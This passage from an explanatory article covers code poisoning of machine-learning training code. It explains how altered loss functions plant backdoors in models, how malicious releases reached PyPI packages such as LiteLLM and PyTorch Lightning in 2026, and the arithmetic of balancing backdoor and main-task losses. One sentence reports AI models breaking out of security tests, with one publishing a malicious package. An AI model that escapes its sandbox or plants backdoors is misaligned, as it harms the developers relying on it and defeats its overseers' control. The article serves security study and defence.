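# Poisoned machine-learning training code in public libraries and repositories, and why developers rarely check it

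## Training code, and what it means to poison it

In a code poisoning attack, the attacker secretly alters the software that defines or trains a machine-learning model, and everyone who trains with the altered version gets a compromised model. The model may do its ordinary job well but give a wrong answer whenever a secret cue appears in the input. It may also leak records from its training data. The attacker does not need access to that data or to the machines that run the training.

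The attack is possible because few developers write all of their own training software. A hospital that wants a model to read scans will usually take published code and run it on its own images. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) named the attack, and most later work on it starts from that paper's description.

### One training step

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training is the search for good values for the weights. *Training code* is the software that does this search. It loads the data, defines the model, computes how wrong the model is and changes the weights.

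Suppose a firm wants to predict taxi fares from distance. Its model multiplies the distance in kilometres by one weight, which starts at 2. The first example in the data is a 3-kilometre trip that cost 9 euros. Given the input 3, the model returns an output of 2 × 3 = 6, which is 3 euros too low. The code then turns this error into a single number, the *loss*, often by squaring it, which gives 9 here.

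The code next computes the *gradient*, the direction in which a change to the weight raises the loss fastest. For this model and loss, the gradient is 2 × (output − correct answer) × input, or 2 × (−3) × 3 = −18. The minus sign means that a higher weight would lower the loss. At a weight of 2.001, for example, the loss is about 8.98. The code therefore moves the weight in the opposite direction from the gradient, by an amount that depends on a setting called the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01, the new weight is 2 − 0.01 × (−18) = 2.18. The model now predicts 6.54 euros for the same trip, and the loss drops to about 6.05. If every trip in the data cost 3 euros a kilometre, many such steps would bring the weight to 3.

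Large models differ from this one mainly in scale. They have millions or billions of weights, and the code handles examples in batches and uses backpropagation to compute the gradient for all the weights at once. In the usual notation, θ is the model, *x* an input, *y* the correct answer and *L* the rule for measuring error. The loss is ℓ = *L*(θ(*x*), *y*), the gradient is ∇ℓ, and the code moves each weight a small distance against its component of the gradient. After training, the developer normally tests the model on examples left out of training and records how often its answers are correct.

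Now suppose that one line of the taxi firm's code halves the correct fare before comparing it with the output. The fare in the data is still 9 euros, but the code compares 6 with 4.5. This gives a loss of 2.25 and a gradient of 2 × 1.5 × 3 = 9, so the code lowers the weight to 1.91. Over many trips the weight settles at 1.5, half the right value. Meanwhile the loss on the developer's screen falls towards zero, because the code measures it against the halved fare. The data and the line that updates the weight are correct, and only the calculation of the loss is wrong. Anyone who compared the finished model's predictions with real fares would notice a change this crude, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to keep the model's answers right in ordinary cases.

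### Where the code comes from

In PyTorch, a widely used open-source framework, the step above takes about four lines, one each to apply the model, compute the loss, work out the gradients and update the weights. Each line runs a good deal of code that the developer did not write.

| Part of the training code | What it does | Who usually writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Data loading | Reads the examples, shuffles them and groups them into batches | The developer writes the part that fits the firm's own files; the framework supplies the shuffling and batching |
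| Model definition | Sets out the formula into which the weights go | A training library, a research repository or the publisher of a downloaded model |
| Loss computation | Turns the model's misses into one number | The framework for standard formulas; a library or research repository for specialised ones |
| Gradients and weight updates | Work out and apply the change to each weight | The framework |
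| The training loop | Repeats the step over all the data | A training library, or the developer from a published example |
| Settings | Fix the learning rate, the number of passes and so on | The developer, often starting from someone else's values |

A framework such as PyTorch supplies general building blocks. A training library is built on a framework and supplies whole models and a ready-made training loop. A research repository is the code that scientists publish with a paper so that others can repeat or extend the work. Developers tend to take loss code in particular from outside sources. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov looked at the three most popular PyTorch repositories at the time on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and found several loss computations in each, specific to particular image and language tasks. Two of the repositories, fairseq and fast.ai, kept the loss in separate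 modules. The third, transformers, computed it inside each model's code, so a developer who chose a model also got its loss.

The least involved users supply only a file path, a few settings and one command. Chen and Pattabiraman (2025) consider such a user in *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models*. This user holds valuable data, such as clinical records, but is not an expert in machine learning and runs an off-the-shelf codebase without changing it.

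The code most often reaches such users through a *package registry*, a public store from which developers install software by name. The main registry for Python, the language of most machine learning, is the Python Package Index, or PyPI. A package often needs other packages, called its *dependencies*, to work. The installer automatically fetches these and their own dependencies, so a developer who asks for one package may receive dozens. It also takes the newest release that fits unless the developer has *pinned* the dependency, meaning fixed it to one exact version or to the fingerprint of one exact file.

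Research code more often travels as a direct copy of a repository. Developers may keep and modify such a copy, which then becomes a *fork* and develops separately from the original. Code can also come from public collections of finished models, the best known of which is run by Hugging Face. Every model download there includes a file of weights, and some also include program files because the standard libraries do not support the model's unusual design. These program files, called *remote model code*, run on the user's machine when the model loads, usually after the user has switched on an option that permits it.

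### Poisoned code, poisoned data and poisoned weights

*Code poisoning* is secretly altering training or model code so that the models it produces are compromised. The harm has to end up in the model, and it can take the form of a backdoor or a leak. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that the model shows only on inputs with a certain feature, called the *trigger*. For example, a model that sorts film reviews might count every review that contains a certain name as favourable. A leak lets somebody who knows the right questions learn from the model's answers what was in the training data.

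An attacker could put the same backdoor into the taxi firm's model in other ways. In *data poisoning*, the attacker adds false trips to the fare records, and the unaltered code fits the model to them. In *weight poisoning*, the attacker opens the finished model's file and changes the 3 to 1.5. In code poisoning, the attacker changes the training code so that it produces a wrong model from accurate records, without anyone editing the weight file.

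Defences against poisoned data or weights do not necessarily stop poisoned code. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that data poisoning fails where the owner produces the data and guards it well, as with images from secure cameras. Altered training code would still work on those images. A firm that suspects its weights can retrain from scratch, and one that suspects its data can clean the records before retraining. But retraining with poisoned code repeats the attack, as does using that code to train a different model.

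Poisoned training code differs from ordinary malicious software, although one package could contain both. A package that claims to be a machine-learning tool but steals the developer's passwords is ordinary malware, because it leaves the models the developer trains unaffected. Chen and Pattabiraman's set-up suggests a way to distinguish the two. They assume that the victim runs the code in a secure environment that lets nothing out except the trained model. Password-stealing code would fail there because it couldn't send the passwords to anyone, but poisoned training code would still work because the model itself carries the harm out.

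Gong, Wang and colleagues (2024) use a broader definition in *Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning*. They define malicious code poisoning as the stealthy injection of harmful code into the training process, and they list data theft among its possible results, along with backdoors and changed behaviour. Under that definition, code that only uploads the training set to the attacker's server would count. The narrower definition is more useful for the questions that follow, because direct theft leaves traces that security staff already know how to look for, such as an unexpected network connection, and a compromised model may leave none of them.

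### Blind attackers and wide nets

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call an attack *blind* when the attacker supplies code but sees neither the training data, nor the training run, nor the model's weights. In their account, the attacker knows the task, the likely designs of the model and the general kind of data, but has to write code that will work on examples and weights he has never seen. He cannot adjust the code later if it fails. Chen and Pattabiraman's attacker is also blind during training, but can query the finished model from outside, as any customer of an online service can. He also already has some records and wants to test whether they were in the training data.

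*Wide-net poisoning* is code poisoning through a public source, where the victims are whoever uses the code rather than targets chosen in advance. An attacker targeting a particular bank can study its systems, bribe an employee, tailor the hidden behaviour to its business and try again if the first attempt fails. Someone who alters a public library has none of these advantages, but does not need to break into any particular firm. They are also not told who the victims are, and a backdoor in a model is worth little to a person who does not know where that model is running.

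Blindness and a wide net usually go together, but neither implies the other. A contractor who writes training code for a single hospital and never enters the building is blind but has chosen the victim. An attack through a public source can also target a single company. Gong and colleagues describe attackers who upload packages to public registries under the names of a company's internal libraries, hoping that the company's installer will fetch the outside version.

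The attack that Gong and colleagues themselves propose targets federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own private data and send a central server only the changes to the weights. The attacker, who runs the server, gives participants altered code that packs private training examples into the weights, then extracts the examples from the updates they send back. This is code poisoning, since the compromised model carries the data, but it is neither blind nor wide-net, because the attacker knows who the victims are and receives the results of every round.

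### Hard cases

An accidental bug in a loss function can have the same effect as an attack. If a programmer at the taxi firm halves the fares by mistake, perhaps by confusing two currencies, the weight goes to 1.91 and then to 1.5, as before. Popular libraries have shipped bugs in their loss computations, and users unknowingly trained models with them. Such a bug is not code poisoning, because nobody altered the code in order to compromise the models. A reader of the code cannot always tell whether a change was deliberate, and the difference may matter little to the person with the broken model. But a bug is much more likely to be discovered, because it often lowers the model's ordinary accuracy, whereas an attacker picks a change that leaves accuracy alone.

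A downloaded model that ships with its own program files can fall under several headings at once. If the files steal passwords when the model loads, they are ordinary malware. If the files are clean but somebody has tampered with the numbers in the weight file, the download is a case of weight poisoning. If the files define the model so that further training on the user's data plants a backdoor, the case is code poisoning, because the files are then training code that came from a stranger. A program file that makes the model misbehave on a trigger immediately, with unaltered weights and no further training, is harder to classify. It seems best to count it as poisoned model code. The user relies on the code and the weights together, and the alteration is in the code, so retraining the weights would not remove it.

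Employees who sabotage their employer's own training runs are the hardest case to classify. The best-known example comes from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and much of it remains in dispute. In October 2024 the company confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August. Its statement, quoted in English in Futurism's *Intern Fired by TikTok Owner for Sabotaging Its AI Model*, said he had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project, but that the company's commercial projects and large models were unaffected. ByteDance then sued the former intern, Tian Keyu. Wency Chen (2024) reported in the *South China Morning Post* that a Beijing court had accepted the case, in which the company accused him of tampering with code and demanded 8 million yuan (about 1.1 million US dollars) and a public apology. According to TechNode (2024), the company said the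 tampering took place in June and July 2024 and that he was unhappy about how resources were allocated. A Reuters story published in The Star as *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) noted that a claim of that size against an intern is unusual in China. The same story identified the target as ByteDance's infrastructure for training large language models, which is hard to reconcile with the company's statement that its large models were unaffected.

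Tian admits to part of this. He told Bloomberg that he had shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers, and that this was wrong (relayed in IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, October 2026). In a podcast a few days later, he said he had intervened about five times in about ten days, using a program GPT had written for him to stop or stall the other intern's jobs (compared with other accounts in 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧*, 2026). He denied harming anyone else's research.

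Former colleagues dispute his account in a document they have circulated. They allege that he interfered with two projects for about four months, and say the team found altered parts of PyTorch on one of its machines in late July 2024. They also accuse him of tampering with the stored weights of a model that one project relied on, according to 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026). Reporters at 凤凰网科技 looked up three people who signed the document and found that two were joint first authors on one of the affected projects. That is some reason to think the document is authentic, but it does not settle whether the allegations are true, and no court is known to have ruled on them.

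The lawsuit has so far gone largely against ByteDance. The court of first instance found a breach of contract and ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan, but rejected the company's claim for 8 million yuan and its demand for an apology, according to 凤凰网科技. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026. The text of the judgment is not public, and accounts of it differ on one point. 凤凰网科技 and IT之家 report that Tian also forfeited his intern's pay, while Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals three years of that pay plus some of the company's legal costs.

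Whether this was code poisoning depends on whose account is right. Stopping a colleague's program wastes time and computing power but compromises no model, so what Tian admits to falls outside the definition. The former colleagues allege that he secretly changed the framework so that training would go wrong. That comes much closer, although the aim would have been to make models fail visibly, not to hide behaviour in models that seem to work. Neither account describes wide-net poisoning, because the target was inside one company and the person responsible worked there, with a login to its machines.

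Another Chinese case shows how loosely people use the language of attacks on AI. 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) reports that an engineer received a prison sentence of five years and ten months for deleting 89 terabytes of his employer's files, which halted model training there. The report describes it as Beijing's first criminal case over the destruction of an AI model, but the engineer altered no training code.

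### The argument in four premises

The argument that wide-net poisoning is a real danger has four premises and a conclusion, which use two more terms. A *check* is anything a developer does to test code they obtained, or the model it produces, before relying on it. An *audit* is a check that examines the code itself for harmful functionality.

1. Altered code can reach many developers, because they install it from the same public sources.
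2. Code alone can compromise a model, even when the attacker never sees the data, the training run or the weights.
3. Developers do not read the code they obtain, so they do not find the alteration by audit.
4. The ordinary tests that developers do run, on the code and on the finished model, miss the change.

Therefore one alteration to public code can compromise many models without anyone noticing.

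The premises about reach and code-only compromise establish that poisoned code can do widespread damage, and the other two establish that it can go unnoticed. The second claim is more fragile because a public library has, in effect, one master copy, so a single reader who spots the alteration and reports it can protect everyone who installs the library afterwards. The argument therefore requires more than most developers not reading the code. It must be likely that, until many people have trained with the altered lines, nobody reads them with understanding or those who do see nothing wrong. It must also be likely that nobody's tests expose the change during that time, since one user with an unusual test could alert the rest.

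The conclusion is also only about what can happen, and it could be true even if no attacker had ever tried it. Whether anyone will try depends on factors the premises leave out, such as how much a thief can already earn from stolen passwords with far less trouble.

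## How altered code reaches many developers at once

Very many developers install the same public code, and there is plenty of evidence that outsiders can alter it. By late 2026, attackers had repeatedly put harmful code into widely used packages, including some that people use to train models. All of it was ordinary malware, however. How relevant these incidents are to poisoned training code depends on whether a subtler change could spread by the same routes and how long it would remain in place.

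### Ways in

The most direct way to reach many developers is to steal the credentials that a project uses to publish. A registry accepts a new release from anyone who presents the project's upload token, a long password meant for software. A thief with the token can publish under the project's real name, and the installer then delivers the thief's version to everyone who asks for the newest one. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how one theft leads to more. Malware in one package collects tokens from the developers who install it, some of those developers maintain packages of their own, and the thieves then alter those packages too.

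Attackers can also take over the build system. Large projects usually use an automated release pipeline that fetches the source code, assembles the package and sends it to the registry, often with a digital signature. Whoever controls the pipeline can alter the package without changing the public source code.

Attackers may also get developers to install the wrong package by mistake. Typosquatters publish packages under names that differ from popular ones by a letter or a hyphen. According to PyPI, most malware on the registry arrives in new packages, which either use such lookalike names or come from authors who try to persuade people to install them. Developers create 700 to 800 new projects there every day, and PyPI relies on outside security researchers to help scan them.

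AI coding assistants may also recommend packages that have plausible names but do not exist. An attacker who knows which names assistants tend to invent can register one, so a developer who types the suggested name correctly still gets the attacker's code. Lookalike and invented names both reach fewer people than a hijacked project does, since they catch only developers who get a name wrong or receive a bad suggestion. None of the hijackings described below began with an invented name.

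An attacker can also publish a copy of a well-known research repository with a few lines changed. Forks also make an alteration last longer, because when maintainers delete bad lines from the original, any fork that already has those lines keeps them until its owner merges the fix.

Open-source projects also accept changes from strangers. A contributor proposes a change, called a pull request, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it. Unlike on the other routes, the maintainer is supposed to read the new code before release, so the attacker relies on the maintainer not noticing anything wrong.

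### LiteLLM, twice in one year

The two best-documented cases both affected LiteLLM, a library that lets a program send requests to many companies' language models through one interface but does not train models. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that the library had more than 95 million downloads a month in March 2026.

On 24 March attackers uploaded two releases of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, which searched the user's machine for passwords, cloud keys and cryptocurrency wallets and sent what they found to a server the attackers controlled. The malicious code in 1.82.8 ran every time Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM. *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), the official advisory in the public vulnerability database OSV, attributes the attack to an upload token that leaked through Trivy, a security scanner the attackers had already compromised. Datadog Security Labs traced the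 same campaign through several other developer tools and to telnyx, a telephony library, which it reached three days later. Researchers at the security firm Endor Labs, quoted by ITPro, found the malicious code in the packages on PyPI but not in the project's GitHub repository, so a developer who read the source there before installing would have found nothing wrong.

Sources disagree on how long the bad releases were available. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. Willison's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) cites Daniel Hnyk, who counted 46,996 downloads over 46 minutes in PyPI's public data. PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads, while Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) gives about three hours. PyPI's figures deserve the most weight because its staff run the registry and imposed the quarantine,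 which blocks further downloads. By their account, the first complaint came 79 minutes after the upload, the quarantine began 72 minutes after that, and 13 users complained in all.

In August, the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of the stolen material and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Amazon's cloud business (Help Net Security, *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*, 2026).

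LiteLLM had meanwhile rebuilt its release process. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists new precautions, including signed container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) and a rule that only one account, tied to a particular office laptop, could publish. In the week of the second attack, the team had temporarily widened the release rights so two engineers could send out daily bug fixes.

On 21 October an attacker used the stolen GitHub tokens of three engineers, one to change the release pipeline, another to approve the release and the third to delete the logs. The changed pipeline took its source from a repository called Berri-AI/litellm instead of the real BerriAI/litellm. The company's own pipeline then "built, signed and published" the malicious version 1.107.0 (LiteLLM, 2026), which again stole credentials and could also load other programs. The official source on GitHub was again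 clean, according to IT-Administrator. The company first said that the tokens had leaked through logs on an internal server open to the internet, but it has since warned that some of its statements that day were inaccurate or incomplete, so this explanation may be too.

### Which of the victims train models

A poisoned loss computation has to be in software that trains models, and most of the packages that attackers compromised in 2026 do something else. In the spring they altered elementary-data, a tool that data engineers use to monitor their pipelines, which has more than a million downloads a month. TechRadar's *Top open source PyPI package with over 1 million downloads each month* gives the maintainers' explanation that the attacker opened a pull request containing malicious code, and a flaw in the project's automation let him publish the code as release 0.23.3 without anyone accepting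 the request. ITPro's *Compromised open source package pushed malicious Elementary CLI release to developers* reports that the release stole cloud credentials, system data and cryptocurrency wallets.

A campaign in May put malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry, and of two packages on PyPI. One of the two was the package programs use to call models from the French company Mistral, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). In November, an attacker uploaded malicious releases of Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents, to PyPI. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that PyPI had already quarantined one release when the attacker, who evidently could still publish, uploaded another. Both releases kept the framework's genuine core, which worked normally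 while the credential stealer ran. Microsoft closed the source repository as a precaution and could not say at the end of November when it would reopen, according to ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*.

PyTorch Lightning is itself a training library, and on 30 April 2026 attackers published two altered releases of it, 2.6.2 and 2.6.3. The maintainers' advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), found functionality "consistent with a credential harvesting mechanism" and told users to go back to 2.6.1. It did not identify the cause, but Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* (2026) attributes the releases to a hijacked publisher account. Paganini's *Malicious PyTorch Lightning update hits AI supply chain security* (2026) describes a hidden program that started as soon as a developer imported the library. The attackers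 could have changed the code that trains other people's models, but they used their access to steal passwords.

In an older case of this kind, attackers altered the Ultralytics package in December 2024, when it had hundreds of thousands of downloads a day. Developers use the package to train and run models that find objects in images. Its founder confirmed that versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 contained code for mining cryptocurrency, according to TechRadar's *Popular Python AI library hacked to deliver malware*, and users soon reported two more bad versions. Another case, in 2022, involved torchtriton, a dependency of PyTorch. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) briefly mentions that the attackers took SSH keys, which give access to remote machines.

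Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its AI models had broken out of misconfigured security tests, and that one of them, Mythos 5, had published a malicious package on PyPI. The package ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). *Edition 14* (Hakan, 2026) identifies it as mlflow-ui, a name that would have looked familiar to people who train models because MLflow is a popular tool for recording training runs.

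None of the reports on these incidents describes a package that altered the models its users trained. The payloads took credentials or computing power. This is weak evidence that nobody has tried to alter models, because people noticed these packages through the theft or the mining, and a package that did neither might not have made the news. But the reports also contain no evidence that model-altering packages exist.

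### Code that arrives with a model

Remote model code, the program files that come with some downloaded models, reaches developers without any package registry. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, surveyed the 60 top text-generation models on Hugging Face and found that nearly half require the user to run code from the model's publisher. This code includes both files that load with the model and separate repositories that the user has to obtain. They attribute the requirement to unusual designs, such as those of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-VL, and note that thousands of models derived from these have the same requirement. They also built an attack that uses remote model code to make a model memorise secrets from its owner's data.

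Sixty models are a small sample, and the most popular models tend to come from well-known companies that have a reputation to protect. There is less reason to trust the many less popular ones. Li and colleagues cite a larger study by Siddiq and colleagues (2026), which found that more than 45,000 repositories on five platforms contain model code that runs automatically. None of the platforms isolates that code from the rest of the user's machine.

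These counts show how widely altered code could spread. To gauge how far dubious models actually spread, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged. They found 3,757 of them, or 22 per cent, in at least one project. The names appeared in more than 21,000 places across more than 5,000 repositories, and the flagged models had also passed into 419 fine-tuned descendants and over 1,200 running applications. One of them, which judges whether a text is positive or negative, had been downloaded 655,000 times, fine-tuned into 24 descendants and used in 82 applications.

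A flagged model is not necessarily malicious, because the scanner behind the database also flags files in a format that can run hidden commands on loading, even if they contain none. A model's name in a repository also does not prove that anybody ran it. The study does show that a public warning fails to stop a model from spreading. Three-quarters of the flagged models appeared in no project at all, so somebody who uploads an altered model cannot count on anyone using it. A popular package already has users, which is why thieves go after its token.

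### From downloads to victims

A rough count of altered copies needs only three numbers:

*N* = *r* × *t* × *u*

The number of times an altered release is downloaded is roughly the package's downloads per minute, multiplied by the minutes the release is available and the share of installs that take the newest release. A package with 95 million downloads in a 30-day month averages about 2,200 a minute. If every install takes the newest release, the altered release would get about 88,000 downloads in the 40 minutes of availability that LiteLLM reported in March, or about 334,000 in the 152 minutes that PyPI reported.

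The real count was 119,000. Pinning accounts for much of the difference. PyPI, using a somewhat lower traffic figure, estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installs were unpinned. Many of the people who ran those installs may never have heard of LiteLLM, because other packages can install it as a dependency. Hnyk, as reported by Willison, found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88 per cent of which had version requirements that allowed the bad releases.

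A library with a hundredth of LiteLLM's traffic would get 950,000 downloads a month. If an alteration to it went unnoticed for six months, the altered code would be in 5.7 million downloads, or about 2.6 million if only 45 per cent of installs take the newest release. The lower figure is probably too low, because users who pin a version eventually upgrade, and every later release would contain the altered lines. On either figure, the smaller library would deliver many more altered copies than LiteLLM did in two and a half hours, because the longer exposure more than makes up for the lower traffic.

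Journalists sometimes confuse the number of downloads with the number of victims, though. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026) refers to hundreds of thousands of developers who rely on the toolkit daily, but this is based on a figure of almost 200,000 downloads a month. It estimates that users downloaded the malicious versions about 150 times.

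Most of the gap between downloads and people comes from automation. Many firms test their software on servers that reinstall every package for each test. A server that does this 20 times a day produces 3,600 downloads in 180 days, so if all 5.7 million downloads came from such servers, they would represent about 1,600 firms. Some of those firms would only run finished models, and others would train models without calling the altered function. If one in ten used that function in training, 160 firms would have compromised models.

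Those rates are made up for the example. The real figures from the March theft are 119,000 downloads and 2,488 corporate domains, or about 48 downloads per domain. The ratio is crude because the archive may not contain every victim and leaves out people without a corporate domain.

Download counts can also understate how many people use a package. A company may download a package once into an internal store and install it from there on hundreds of machines. PyPI also doesn't count people who get a package in a container image, and LiteLLM's bad release was also distributed that way in October. Still, even 160 firms with secretly compromised models would be enough to support the premise that altered code can reach many developers.

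### How long a quiet change would last

The result of that calculation depends mostly on the six-month figure, and the incidents of 2026 give little reason to expect altered code to last that long.

| Package | Published | Use | Time until removal from PyPI | Source for the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 24 March 2026 | Sending requests to language models | 2 hours 32 minutes | PyPI |
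| telnyx 4.87.1 and 4.87.2 | 27 March 2026 | Telephone services | 3 hours 42 minutes | PyPI |
| elementary-data 0.23.3 | Spring 2026 | Monitoring data pipelines | About 12 hours | ITPro |
| PyTorch Lightning 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 | 30 April 2026 | Training models | About a day at most | Paganini |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | 21 October 2026 | Sending requests to language models | 1 hour 44 minutes | Help Net Security |
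| Agent Framework 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 | 17 November 2026 | Building AI agents | 31 minutes and about 8 minutes | TechRadar |

Detection can be even faster. Several security companies spotted the October release of LiteLLM within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026), although it then stayed on PyPI for more than an hour and a half. PyPI now also lets a pool of trusted reporters trigger a quarantine automatically, which is how it dealt with telnyx.

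Malicious code that is available only briefly is less effective for poisoning training than for stealing credentials. A credential stealer acts within moments of installation or of the next time Python starts. Altered training code does nothing until the developer trains a model with it, and someone who installs it and starts training a week later will probably have heard the warning by then.

Defenders of the premise can answer that these releases were conspicuous. According to Snyk, the March malware came to light because a bug in it used up all the memory on a user's machine. A user of elementary-data noticed a block of encoded text in the new release. The stealers all had to read files that a library of their kind has no reason to open, and then send the contents somewhere. A changed line in a loss computation only does arithmetic, like the lines around it.

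An ordinary bug in LiteLLM suggests how long a quiet fault can last in a busy library. In July 2026, two LiteLLM releases stopped reusing stored prompts for some customers, whose daily spending rose two- to threefold even though every answer they received was still correct. LiteLLM says the fault lasted six days. The comparison with malware is loose, since writing a fix takes longer than withdrawing a release. But those customers could notice their rising bills, while the owner of a backdoored model with good test scores would have no similar warning.

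This answer holds for the payload but doesn't account for the traces left by the break-in. On both occasions, LiteLLM's packages on PyPI contained code that was missing from the public source, and an altered loss function published through a stolen token or a hijacked pipeline would create the same mismatch. Maintainers may also notice a release that none of them made. After the March attack, LiteLLM's staff checked the last 20 versions by hand, and an outside firm reviewed them independently. Stolen credentials therefore seem a poor way to keep a popular library altered for six months, even if the payload is hard to notice.

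A lasting change would more likely be in the source itself, because a maintainer had accepted it, and anyone could read it there. Forks and remote model code are harder to check by comparison, because a fork is meant to differ from its original and the code for a new kind of model may not exist anywhere else.

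## How altered training code plants hidden behaviour in a model

The most direct evidence that altered code alone can compromise a model comes from Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, who wrote an altered loss computation and trained models with it. They did not change the data, the design of the model, the learning rate or the lines that update the weights. The resulting models did their ordinary tasks about as well as clean models, but usually gave the attacker's answer when a trigger appeared.

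### A second task in the same model

The altered code trains the model on both the developer's main task, such as naming the object in a photograph, and the attacker's backdoor task, which is to give a particular wrong answer when the trigger is present. Whenever the code receives a batch of real examples, it makes copies with the trigger added, labels them with the answers the attacker wants, and computes a loss on the copies as well. It then passes a mixture of the two losses to the rest of the training code, which updates the weights for both tasks. The copies exist only in memory during that step, so the developer's data files stay unchanged.

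A small addition to the taxi firm's model shows why this need not reduce accuracy on ordinary bookings. Suppose the model has another input, which is 1 if the passenger's booking note contains the word "heron" and 0 otherwise. The model multiplies this input by a second weight and adds the result to the fare. No passenger in the firm's records has written "heron", so the input is always 0 in training. The gradient for the second weight is therefore also 0, and unaltered training code leaves the weight at its starting value of 0.

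The altered code copies each trip, then sets the number to 1 in the copy and takes 3 euros off the correct fare. Training on the real trips and the copies together brings the first weight to 3, as before, and the second to −3. Every ordinary fare is still right because the second weight multiplies a zero, but a passenger who writes "heron" pays 3 euros less.

Image models have much more room for hidden behaviour. Countless pixel patterns never occur in real photographs, and a model with millions of weights can learn to respond to one of them with little effect on its other abilities.

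Let *x*′ be an input with the trigger and *y*′ the answer the attacker wants for it. A backdoored model θ′ gives θ′(*x*) = *y* on ordinary inputs and θ′(*x*′) = *y*′ on inputs with the trigger. The attacker supplies one function that turns *x* into *x*′ and another that turns *y* into *y*′. For photographs, the first might draw a few pixels in a corner and the second might replace every answer with "hen". Neither function depends on the particular photographs or on the weights, so an attacker can write both before knowing who will run them.

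The trigger can also be something that occurs naturally, such as a name in a film review. Such a trigger has to be rare in the developer's data, because the two tasks require different answers on inputs that contain it, and a model cannot give both.

### Balancing the two losses

The altered code returns a weighted sum of the two losses:

ℓ = α₁ℓ₁ + α₂ℓ₂

Here ℓ₁ is the loss on the main task, ℓ₂ is the loss on the backdoor task, and the coefficients α₁ and α₂ set how much each loss counts. If α₂ is too small, the model never learns the backdoor, and if it is too large, accuracy on the main task suffers. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov sometimes add a third loss, which makes the backdoor harder for detectors to find.

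The right pair of coefficients depends on the data and the model. An attacker who controls the training can try several pairs and keep the best, but a blind attacker cannot. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov add that even the best fixed pair may be a poor compromise when two tasks conflict.

Their solution is to let the code choose the coefficients while it runs. They use the multiple gradient descent algorithm, an existing method for training one model on several objectives. It computes a separate gradient for each loss and then looks for the coefficients that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

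minimise ‖α₁∇ℓ₁ + α₂∇ℓ₂‖², with α₁ + α₂ = 1 and neither coefficient below 0

Suppose a model has two weights, and at some step the main-task gradient is (2, 0) and the backdoor gradient is (0, 1). The combined gradient is (2α₁, 1 − α₁), and its squared length is 4α₁² + (1 − α₁)². This is smallest at α₁ = 0.2, so the coefficients are 0.2 and 0.8 and the combined gradient is (0.4, 0.8). With a learning rate of 0.01, the code lowers the first weight by 0.004 and the second by 0.008. The main loss falls by about 2 × 0.004 = 0.008, and the backdoor loss by about 1 × 0.008 = 0.008. If the attacker had fixed both coefficients at 0.5, the combined gradient would have been (1, 0.5), and the main loss would have fallen by about 0.02 and the backdoor loss by only about 0.005.

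Fixed coefficients can do worse when the gradients conflict. Suppose the main-task gradient is (3, 0) and the backdoor gradient is (−1, 1), so lowering the first weight helps the main task but harms the backdoor. With equal coefficients, the combined gradient is again (1, 0.5), and the same small step lowers the main loss by about 0.03 but raises the backdoor loss by about 0.005. The algorithm instead chooses coefficients of about 0.29 and 0.71, and both losses fall by about 0.005.

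The two losses fall by different amounts when one gradient is much shorter than the other and points roughly the same way, because the algorithm then gives the shorter gradient all the weight. When the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, no step improves both tasks, and the combined gradient is zero. Several of the experiments used Adam, a common update rule that rescales the step for each model parameter, so the arithmetic above holds only approximately for them.

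The attacker's code computes the gradients to find the coefficients and returns one number, the combined loss. The developer's own code then calculates the update from that number as usual, so the attacker's code never changes the weights directly.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested how much choosing the loss coefficients automatically helps on a model that reads two-digit numbers and has two backdoors. They write that main-task accuracy is better by "at least 3%" than with fixed coefficients, but their results show 96.04 per cent with automatic coefficients and 94.48 per cent with the three losses weighted equally, a difference of about 1.6 percentage points. On the backdoor tasks the gaps were 1.4 and 2.0 points.

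A blind attacker could also write equal coefficients in advance. In this test, they produced two backdoors that each worked more than 93 per cent of the time, and main-task accuracy was only 1.3 points below that of a clean model. The balancing method therefore improved the attack here but wasn't necessary. This strengthens the case that these attacks are dangerous, since a cruder one would have worked too. However, reading digits is an easy task, and equal coefficients might fail on harder ones.

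### What the experiments found

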